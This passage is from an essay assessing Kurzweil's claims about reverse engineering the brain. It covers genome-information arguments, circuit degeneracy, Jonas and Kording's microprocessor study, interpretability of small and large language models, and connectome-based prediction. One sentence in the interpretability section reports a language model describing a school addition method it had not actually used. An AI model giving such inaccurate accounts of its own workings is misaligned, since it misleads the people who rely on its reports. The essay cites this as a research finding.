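Kurzweil acknowledged that such tests do not prove a model perfect. They also do not prove that it works the way the brain does, as Marr and Poggio found with their algorithm for seeing depth. Watts has a stronger case because he built his model from findings about the brain regions.

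These regions may not be representative of the rest of the brain. Researchers know what sounds the early stages of hearing have to process, and the cerebellum is unusually regular. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella argued that the primary visual cortex is one of the easiest areas to reverse engineer because it contains a grid of neurons that corresponds to the field of view. The regions that support abstract thought have no such layout. Novella wrote that scientists had no idea how a pattern of connections comes to represent a word and link it to its spelling, its meaning and memories of its use.

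Kurzweil's own count also allows a rough check on the speed of progress. In 2006 he said that scientists had very detailed models of about two dozen brain regions. If that number had doubled every year, it would have reached nearly 400 by 2010. Even if it had doubled only every five years, it would have reached nearly 400 in 2026, and neuroscientists have nothing close to that many.

### The genome as a measure of the brain's design

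Kurzweil's most original argument tries to show that the brain's design is simple enough for people to work out. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a report of the calculation, which runs as follows:

1. The brain's design is in the genome, which has 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the total is 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's rounding.
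2. Much of this is repetition, and without it the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Kurzweil has given different figures elsewhere. In 2002 he put the brain's share at 12 million bytes, and in 2006 he put the whole compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes.

The second step is doubtful as he states it. He says lossless compression, which allows the original to be restored exactly, reduces the genome to 50 million bytes. But programs designed for DNA usually shrink a human genome by only about a fifth. A better defence of his number is that much of the genome seems to do little. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection has preserved less than a tenth of human DNA, and 8% of the total would be about 60 million bytes. His conclusion holds either way,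 because even the uncompressed genome contains far less information than the brain.

Kurzweil argues that so little information can produce 100 trillion connections because the design repeats itself with random variation. He compares it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that a computer can draw by repeating one short formula, *z* → *z*<sup>2</sup> + *c*. In his account of the cerebellum, a few genes specify a module made of four types of neuron, and development repeats the module ten billion times with small random differences. The child then fills this largely random network with useful information by learning to walk, talk and catch a ball.

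An adult brain contains far more information than its design. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that recording the synapses of one brain would take a million billion bits, or about 125 trillion bytes. By his figures, that record is about 2.5 million times as long as the design, which takes 50 million bytes. In the 2006 lecture, he gave a higher estimate for the full state of a brain, thousands of trillions of bytes.

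If the argument is sound, it helps only people looking for the brain's general principles. They need to work out something about as long as a large computer program, and they can let a machine gather its own experience. Someone copying an individual brain has to measure almost everything about it that the genome doesn't specify.

An engineer who wants a working cerebellum can generate new random wiring that obeys the same constraints, but someone copying an individual brain has to record the existing wiring, including its random variation, because learning has adjusted those particular connections. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman argues that each brain is unique and constantly changing, and that the same input never produces the same set of signals twice.

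### What the length of the genome leaves out

Myers called the claim that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". The genome holds a set of molecular tools and rules for when to use them. Cells apply those rules while responding to one another and to their surroundings, and a brain grows out of billions of these interactions. Myers described the genome as the data and the organism's development as the program.

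He illustrated this with a protein called RHEB, a chain of 184 amino acids. By Kurzweil's accounting, it should need about 12 bytes of code. But RHEB helps regulate how cells multiply, and nobody can understand its role without knowing how it interacts with three other proteins. Biologists had to learn this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others, because they could not have read it from the sequence.

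*Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes Kurzweil's reply that Myers had misunderstood the purpose of the argument. Kurzweil said he had never proposed to reverse engineer the brain by decoding the genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also said he had predicted that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades, rather than the one decade the press had reported.

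Myers remained unconvinced. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor is no way to measure how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. This is a good objection to using the genome to measure an adult brain, but Kurzweil had already said that experience adds information. Programmers write the games separately, much as a person acquires knowledge after birth. The analogy therefore supports the distinction in Kurzweil's own numbers between the brain's design and an individual brain.

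Myers's point about development is stronger. A complete accounting would look something like this:

information in a newborn's brain ≤ genome + machinery that reads the genome + effects of the surroundings + chance

Kurzweil counts only the genome, but the machinery that builds a brain from it includes the contents of the egg and the chemistry of every protein. That machinery may have a short description in the laws of physics, but nobody can use those laws to compute how an egg develops into a brain. So the design could be as compact as Kurzweil says and still be extremely hard to discover. His comparison with the Mandelbrot set has the same weakness, because someone might never guess the formula from the picture alone, and even with the formula they would need to run it to find out what it draws.

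The conversion from DNA to lines of code is the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument, because the twenty-five million bytes of DNA help cells build a brain and are not a program for recognising a face. An engineer's face-recognition program could be shorter than that DNA or much longer.

Novella also objected to Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment, replying that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and seeing depth with two eyes requires using both of them. The genome is therefore an incomplete account of even a generic brain. This is a smaller problem for the search for principles than Novella suggests, though, because light, sound and gravity are available to every child, and an engineer could expose a machine to them too.

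Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, but in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold could accurately predict the folded shapes of most proteins. Myers had called this problem "an essential first step" and listed it as unsolved. A protein's shape does not reveal everything it does in a cell, but the example is a reason to be careful about assuming that a hard problem in biology will stay hard.

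### Zador's genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has developed similar arithmetic into a theory of what brains inherit. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he starts from the information needed to specify a connection. Picking out one target neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would need almost 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, hundreds of thousands of times as many as the genome holds. Genes must therefore encode wiring rules instead, such as that one type of cell connects to nearby cells of another type. Zador calls this limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck. Yet a foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so compact rules can evidently produce quite complicated behaviour.

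Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small network as a stand-in for the genome. Given labels for two units in a much larger network, it produces the strength of the connection between them. The experiment ran in generations:

1. The small network generates all the weights of the large one.
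2. The large network learns a task, such as recognising images.
3. The researchers adjust the small network so that it reproduces the learned weights as well as it can.
4. The small network generates a new large network, and the cycle starts again.

The small network compressed the weights by several orders of magnitude in some cases. The large networks it generated could perform tasks before any training of their own, sometimes nearly as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the inherited wiring also helped them learn new tasks.

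These results support the central part of Kurzweil's argument, that a short code can carry a lot of ability. They don't show that people could understand the code. The small network also consists of trained weights, and having fewer of them doesn't necessarily make it easier to explain than the large one. The method also discards detail, so the regenerated network performs like its parent but has different weights. This would make the method useless for restoring an individual. Image recognisers are much simpler than brains, and the small network sets each weight directly, whereas genes have to work through living cells.

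### Whether understanding doubles when data does

Even a compact design has to be discovered, and Allen and Greaves expected discovery to slow down. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to expand their theories in increasingly complex ways. Allen and Greaves called this effect the complexity brake and thought it would apply strongly to the brain, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, while a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

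Kurzweil said it was "simply impossible" for every structure and circuit in the brain to be unique, because the design would then require hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. This is a fair reply to Allen and Greaves if they are read literally, but it does not answer their argument about the complexity brake, which concerns how hard it is to discover how the brain works.

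Kurzweil expects knowledge of the brain to grow the way sequencing did in the Human Genome Project. Halfway through that 15-year project, researchers had sequenced 1% of the genome, and critics thought the rest would take centuries. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so only seven more doublings were needed, and the project finished on time.

Novella explained why exponentially better tools might not produce exponentially better understanding of the brain. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first, so faster machines shortened the job in proportion. Understanding a brain may get harder as it proceeds. To illustrate this with an invented figure, he supposed that each further 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If tools doubled in power every year, each step would then take about 3.3 years, since it takes about 3.3 doublings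 to multiply something by ten. Going from 1% to 100% would take more than 300 years instead of seven.

Myers added that Kurzweil had no baseline for measuring progress on the brain. A penny in the bank today, he said, will not be a million dollars in 20 years just because interest is exponential. The genome has a known number of letters, so 1% of it was a definite amount, but nobody can say what percentage of the brain scientists understand now, how much they need to understand, or what would count as a doubling.

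Kurzweil tended to answer such objections with figures about data. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, he responded to a critic, Mr Shapiro, who had written that advances in scanning had not yet brought vastly greater knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil called this inconsistent with the yearly doubling in the quantity and precision of information about the brain's structure and function. Both statements can be true, because people can collect data faster than they learn to interpret them, as they have with language models.

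The genome project itself is another example. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes a report that the finished sequence had not produced the expected range of new drugs, and that some experts thought the volume of information might have slowed the industry for a time. Kurzweil had said in 2002 that scientists had most of the raw data of the genome but still needed to understand it.

In the article that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, Allen and Greaves compared a diagram of the brain to a diagram of a bird's anatomy. Even a complete diagram of the bird would not be enough to simulate flight, because an engineer would also have to know how the parts work together.

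Even a partial understanding of the brain can be useful. Kurzweil told Allen that he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI", which does not require a theory of the whole brain. In the 2006 lecture he said that findings about the early stages of hearing had greatly improved his own speech recogniser. Poggio had similarly told him that methods taken from the early visual cortex improved a computer simulation before Poggio's team understood why they worked.

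Difficulties can also disappear unexpectedly. In 2010 Novella gave speech recognition as an example of diminishing returns, and within a few years deep neural networks had made it much more accurate. But those networks learned from large collections of recorded speech, not from new brain scans. In its outline of Allen's argument, AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Slower progress in neuroscience would not necessarily delay the third.

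### How the claim and its dates have changed

Kurzweil had previously stressed that the brain's many regions work on different principles. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thought, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers that all use the same basic method. Each detects a pattern, such as the crossbar of a letter A, and passes its result up a hierarchy to others that recognise letters, words and ideas. If this is right, one principle could explain much of human thought, and researchers would have less to discover. His claim is a version of the theory that the cortex runs a common algorithm, and the evidence for it comes more from animals than from the genome.

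By 2024 the brain had become less important to Kurzweil's argument about AI. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he credits recent successes to new algorithms and very large amounts of data, and mentions language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. He still expects the Singularity around 2045, which is his name for the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. He expects nanotechnology to bring this about by connecting people's brains to extra layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. This would extend a living brain rather than copy it, so nobody would first have to record everything the brain contains.

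His main dates compare with the position in October 2026 as follows:

| What Kurzweil expected | When he said it | Date he gave | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal computer as fast as the brain, by his own estimate | 1999 | About 2020 | Missed |
| A detailed model of the human brain | 2002 | By 2027 | Not done, with little time left |
| Human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | Not yet due |
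| An understanding of the brain's basic principles | 2010 | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| A copy of one person's brain | 2000 | 2035 | Changed to the 2040s in 2006 |

Kurzweil's predicted date for understanding the brain's principles will be hard to judge. Novella complained that the wording was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim he was right at any time, and that someone might argue scientists already understood the basics in 2010. The prediction of a detailed model is easier to judge, and it will almost certainly turn out to be wrong.

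Human-level AI could still arrive by 2029. If it does, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, which seemed very early to most people in 1999. But he originally expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, and language models learn mainly from text written by people. Their success supports his confidence in cheaper computing much more than his claim that scientists would soon understand the brain.

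## Tests of analysis on systems whose workings are known

Kurzweil expected better data to lead to an understanding of the brain. This is hard to check because nobody has a correct explanation of a brain to compare with proposed ones. Engineers have a correct explanation of a computer chip, and people who build an artificial network know exactly what went into it. Researchers can therefore test whether their methods give the right answer on these systems. If a method fails on a simple machine with perfect data, there is little reason to trust it on a brain.

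### Two machines that behave alike

Two machines could use different methods to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. One looks up each answer in a table of all 144 possible sums. The other sets the hand of a dial to the first number, moves it forward by the second number and reads off where it stops. Both give the same answer to every sum, so someone who can only pose sums and read the answers cannot tell which machine she has.

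She needs another kind of evidence. The dial may take longer to add 11 than to add 1, but a builder could put the same delay into the table. Damage is more revealing because spoiling one entry in the table makes one answer wrong and leaves the other 143 right, while a hand that slips on its axle makes every answer wrong by the same amount.

Either machine will do for someone who only wants a clock adder. But the table does not emulate the dial, because it gets from one state to the next by a different rule.

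Trained networks also arrive at the same behaviour in different ways. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that learned to produce several brain-like rhythms and switch between them. They all had the same task and error measure but started training from different random weights. In nearly all of them, the units that produced the slowest rhythm formed a fairly separate group, but the networks differed in how the three faster rhythms shared units and in how they switched between rhythms. Someone who studied only one of these networks could not have told which features the task required and which were accidents of training.

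*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* measures variation separately in the networks' outputs, activity over time and weights, because networks that agree in one of these can differ in another.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Biologists call it degeneracy when circuits with different components or parameters produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied it in a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker fires a burst first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Biologists already knew which neurons in the circuit connect to which.

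Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model cells and seven synapses. They made five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved plausibly in isolation. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About 20% of these, or 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, from recordings of 99 lobsters. All 15 values fell within the animals' normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

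The circuits that passed differed widely in design. They included all 150 combinations of the model cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the weakest to the strongest. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked three of the successful circuits and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 measurements. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and even within these groups most of the synapses varied over the full range.

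This is encouraging for people looking for principles, because a rule that worked only at one exact setting would be hard to find and to build in another material. The lobster's rhythm seems to depend on looser relationships. The pacemaker inhibits both LP and PY, and each fires when it recovers. In the successful circuits, both tend to receive strong inhibition, which tends to wear off quickly in LP and slowly in PY, so LP fires first. As with Bechtel and Shagrir's genetic switch, an engineer would not need the exact values from any one animal, but she would still have to balance the parts against one another, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed.

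Because of degeneracy, a model built from averages can fail even when every circuit that went into the average works. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to about 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Averaging them gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the averaged circuit fails. Eve Marder's group found a case like this in 2002. They averaged the parameters of many model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, and the model neuron with the averaged parameters fired three.

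Real neurons vary enough for this to matter. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* cites measurements in which individual properties of the same identified neuron differed two- to sixfold. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, however, early researchers of neural circuits assumed that one clear example of a connection between two identified neurons would hold for other animals too.

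Someone copying an individual brain therefore needs that animal's own combination of values, and cannot safely fill gaps in the data with typical values for the species. Normal behaviour is not reliable evidence that the combination is right, because models with similar activity can react very differently to a disturbance such as a change in temperature.

Biologists disagree about how much of this variation exists in real circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own recordings and models to question whether animals build the same circuit from such different parameters. A simulation shows only which parameters would work, and development might keep animals within a much smaller range.

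Some parameters may be safer to borrow from other animals than others. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* models the neurons that drive a leech's heart. One set of values for the cells' own electrical properties reproduced the rhythm of every animal tested, as long as the synaptic strengths could differ. If this is common, someone copying a brain could take the cells' properties from other animals but would still have to measure the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 different models of the lobster circuit and found that the rhythm survived changes to synapses better than changes to the cells, so errors in the cells' properties would do more harm in that circuit.

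### Porcelain and mainframes

If many different circuits can do the same job, people need to decide what counts as reverse engineering one. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) argues that scientists who study the mind have mixed up two methods with incompatible standards of success, and illustrates the methods with two historical cases.

The first example is porcelain, which Europeans bought from China for centuries without knowing how to make it. They tried many ingredients and firing methods, and in 1708 Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, made true hard porcelain. Such a search succeeds when the new material has the same properties as the original, including whiteness and translucency. Only a few recipes work, and each further match makes it more likely that the recipe is right.

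The second is a computer. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to clone the System/360, IBM's successful family of mainframes, and produced the first machine in 1971. They wanted to run IBM's software, so the clone had to give the same output as the original for every program and input. Its internal parts could be completely different, so an unlimited number of designs would have met this standard. One model combined features that no single IBM machine had.

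Similar measurements of two computers prove very little. Guest and colleagues point out that two identical laptops can show unrelated pictures, while a laptop and a much simpler single-board computer can play the same video despite their different hardware.

Guest and colleagues object that many researchers describe the mind as a computation, which commits them to the standard for computers, but then defend their models by the standard for porcelain. In a typical study, researchers train an artificial network to recognise objects and report that activity inside it correlates with activity in the brain. Guest and colleagues argue that if minds are computations, such a correlation is at best irrelevant.

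Guest and colleagues add two further difficulties. A theorem published by Henry Rice in 1953 implies that no general procedure can determine whether two computers are functionally equivalent. Both historical projects also relied partly on spies or documents, but the brain has no designer and so no plans to obtain. The researchers conclude that cognitive scientists should give up reverse engineering and concentrate on building and testing theories.

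Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas wrote in 2018 that evolution need not have produced a system that an abstract description captures perfectly. It may therefore be impossible to understand what a brain computes without looking at its circuits, or to understand the circuits without knowing what they are for. On this view, researchers have good reason to use evidence about both the circuits and their function.

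The two clock adders behave the same, so only evidence about their internal structure or timing can reveal which is which. Such evidence helps answer the narrower question of how one particular machine computes, and is consistent with the claim that both do.

People can still establish that two particular programs are equivalent, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every possible pair. For two clock adders, this takes checking all 144 pairs of inputs. The lack of a designer does make the work harder, but William Harvey worked without design plans when he showed in the seventeenth century that the heart circulates the blood.

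The warning about correlation still holds despite these replies. A network whose activity resembles a brain's may still work differently, so a correlation is weak evidence that someone has found the brain's principles. The warning applies less to copying, because someone copying a brain explicitly aims to reproduce its internal structure as well as its behaviour.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

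Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and simulated all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run games. Jonas and Kording therefore had the equivalent of a perfect connectome, a complete recording of activity and the ability to change any part of the system. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal.

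Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed might wrongly conclude that it was specific to that game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game happened to need an operation that another did not.

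The other methods also produced results that looked reasonable and explained little:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What they knew from the chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples they examined do not directly control brightness |
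| Comparing pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs | The transistors are not independent, and treating them as if they were gives badly wrong predictions for larger groups |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, but no influence of the accumulator on the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers, which are small stores of data |
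| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording had unlimited data, but their analyses did not produce the explanation of a processor that computing students learn. In that explanation, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, stores the result if necessary and moves to the next instruction. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

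An earlier paper, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, describes a similar failure in a hypothetical case. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammers and finds that those with no picture all have a damaged video card. She learns that a computer needs the card to display a picture, but not how the card produces it.

Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that a chip differs greatly from a brain. Neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far greater scale and receive many more inputs, and brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers. But they argue that several differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can measure all of it. The brain also has rhythms, specialised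 parts and components that respond to several things at once, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on the brain.

I am more cautious about the damage experiment for two reasons. First, the program for *Donkey Kong* is in the game cartridge, and the processor only carries out its instructions, so no part of the processor could contain that behaviour. A brain stores its skills in its own synapses, and damage to one region can remove a particular ability and leave others largely intact. Second, starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say the results might have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

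Neuroscientists can also begin with a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who already understood binary numbers, and could control the inputs to one part of the chip, might find an adder by looking for it. Their results are strong evidence that better data alone will not make standard analyses produce an explanation, but much weaker evidence that experiments designed to test a particular idea would fail.

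Copying succeeded on the same chip, which the Visual6502 team could reproduce from its wiring without any of the analyses that failed. But they knew exactly what a transistor does, and every transistor follows the same rule. Jonas and Kording point out that neurons are far more complicated and partly random, so anyone copying a brain still faces the problem of system identification that Koene raised. The chip also tests only copying a generic design, since every 6502 has the same design and the programs come from outside.

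### A small network that researchers understood

Artificial networks are closer to brains than processors are in one respect, because training produces their mechanisms and nobody designs them directly. In the best-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, does arithmetic on a 113-hour clock (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*).

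*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a network that had learned to add two numbers as if on a clock dial. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and then combines the two rotations. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, or one full circle plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

For a clock with *P* hours, the calculation has three steps:

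1. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* and *k* is a whole number, and does the same for *b*.
2. It multiplies these values and combines them using the school formula cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), together with the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct hour.

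With *k* = 1 and 113 hours, an answer that is wrong by one hour still scores about 0.998, so a small error in the scores could rank it first. The network avoids this by adding up the scores for several values of *k*, since only the correct answer scores 1 for all of them.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used this method, rather than assuming it did because the method would work. They found the waves in the network's weights and activity, then removed particular frequencies to check that its performance depended on them as the explanation predicted. This resembles damaging the table or the dial, except that they knew in advance what each kind of damage should do.

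The researchers also used the explanation to follow the network as it learned. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, so it worked like a lookup table and failed on new sums. The rotation method developed gradually while the memorised answers were still there, and the network later discarded most of what it had memorised. During part of its training, tests on familiar sums would therefore not have shown that the mechanism was changing.

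The explanation did not transfer unchanged to every network that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers changed the training settings and got a qualitatively different mechanism. Simple networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as the clock has hours, while small transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes that these mechanisms are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks share a principle, but someone who described them in terms of particular units or frequencies would have missed it.

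The task was also unusually favourable for analysis. It has an exact mathematical definition, the network was tiny, and people already knew the trigonometry the network had learned to use. Nobody has such a definition for recognising a friend's face or writing a sensible letter.

### Large language models

Work on large models has produced partial explanations. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, traced how the approximation's features affected one another, and then changed some of those features in the original model to check the result.

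In one case, the model added 36 and 59. It used one path to approximate the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which it had not used. Even a system that can describe its own workings may therefore be a poor source of information about them.

The Anthropic researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Most attempts fell short, even though the researchers had full access to the model. The fraction does not measure how much of a language model people understand, because the prompts were not a random sample and "satisfying" is a judgement.

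Nanda went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Late in 2025 the team said it had shifted from trying to reverse engineer models completely to methods that help with specific practical problems. As of October 2026, nobody has explained a large language model as fully as Nanda and his colleagues explained their small network. Neuroscientists have much poorer access to brains than these researchers have to models, so better recordings alone are unlikely to give them a complete explanation soon. They may still find useful partial explanations, as the Anthropic researchers did.

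### Predicting activity from wiring

Someone copying a brain does not need to explain a circuit, but does need to know whether the measurements they can make are enough to determine what it will do. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stood in for a brain whose wiring is known, and a "student" network had the same wiring but not the teacher's values for individual neurons.

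In a typical network of this kind, the activity *x<sub>i</sub>* of neuron *i* changes as follows:

*τ* d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*x<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *J<sub>ij</sub>* *φ*(*g<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *J<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, *φ* is the function that converts a neuron's input into its output, and *τ* sets how fast activity changes. The connectome supplies *J*. The student must learn each neuron's gain *g*, which is how strongly it responds, and its bias *b*, which is how easily it becomes active. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections but only 2,000 gains and biases, so knowing the wiring removes most of the unknowns.

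Knowing a network's wiring often does not rule out enough of the possible models of it. In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explained that two networks can share their wiring and perform the same task while their activity differs, so degeneracy can remain even when the wiring is fixed.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then gave the student the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and adjusted the student's gains and biases until its activity matched theirs. With a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the teacher's other neurons well above chance. A student that was not given the wiring failed. The researchers repeated the test with networks based on two real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fruit fly larvae and one from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

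The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing together. For example, if a circuit only tracks a fly's heading, two numbers can describe the direction, however many neurons take part. A few well-chosen recordings may then show what the whole circuit is doing. Researchers can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to choose which neurons to record first.

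This is one of the theory's most encouraging results for copying. If it holds for real brains, copying a large circuit won't require recording every neuron in it. But the relevant number could still be large for a whole brain, which does many things that a circuit for heading does not. Recordings made during one task may also miss patterns that appear only in others.

The student had equations of the same form as the teacher's and had the connection strengths, advantages that a neuroscientist would not have. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, explains that a wiring map does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strong it is. Researchers infer whether it excites or inhibits from the neuron's predicted chemical messenger and estimate its strength from the number of synapses, and both steps introduce errors. But real brains may be easier to predict in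 one way, because Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found that predictions from wiring are more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in brains do.

Predicting activity is also easier than recovering the original parameters. A student network with the wrong gains and biases could match its teacher under normal conditions, then behave differently after damage or new learning. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues used a harder test. They fitted networks to recorded activity, then checked whether the networks could predict the effects of switching particular neurons on or off with light. Networks with realistic biological constraints did better than standard ones. Anyone copying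 an individual brain would also need to pass tests like this, because a model can fit every recording and still have the wrong mechanism.

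## Principles found in animal brains

Switching neurons on and off has also given neuroscientists their best evidence about the principles real brains use. They have largely confirmed one principle, which explains how a fly keeps track of its heading. They agree that the chemical dopamine helps animals learn from rewards, but they dispute the rule it follows. They don't yet know whether the whole neocortex runs a common algorithm, as Kurzweil came to believe.

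### The fly's compass

In 1984 James Ranck reported neurons in the rat's brain that fire only when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Each of these head direction cells has its own preferred direction and keeps it for some time in darkness, so it cannot be responding only to what the rat sees.

By the mid-1990s theorists had worked out how a network could produce such cells. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, described a particularly simple version. It is easiest to picture the cells in a ring, ordered by preferred direction, although they need not be arranged that way in the brain. The ring holds a heading as follows:

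1. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and cells with very different ones inhibit one another.
2. Activity therefore gathers in a single cluster, or bump, which sustains itself and silences the rest of the ring.
3. The pattern of connections is the same all the way round, so the bump is equally stable at any position, and its position stores the heading.

Theorists call this a ring attractor, because the activity always settles into one of a ring of stable states. To follow the animal's turns, the network needs two further groups of cells, one for right turns and one for left:

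1. A right-turn cell fires only when it receives two signals together, one from the compass cell at its own position and one from the balance organs of the inner ear during a turn to the right.
2. It excites the compass cells just to the right of the bump, and the bump moves that way.
3. The bump then activates the next right-turn cells, and the process repeats until the turn ends. A faster turn produces a stronger signal, which moves the bump faster.

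The network adds up turning speed to get heading, much as the circuit studied by Bechtel and Shagrir adds up eye velocity to get eye position. Skaggs and colleagues suggested that the same method might control the eyes. The network also accumulates small errors, so their model included connections from visual cells. These connections change with experience, which allows familiar landmarks to correct the heading.

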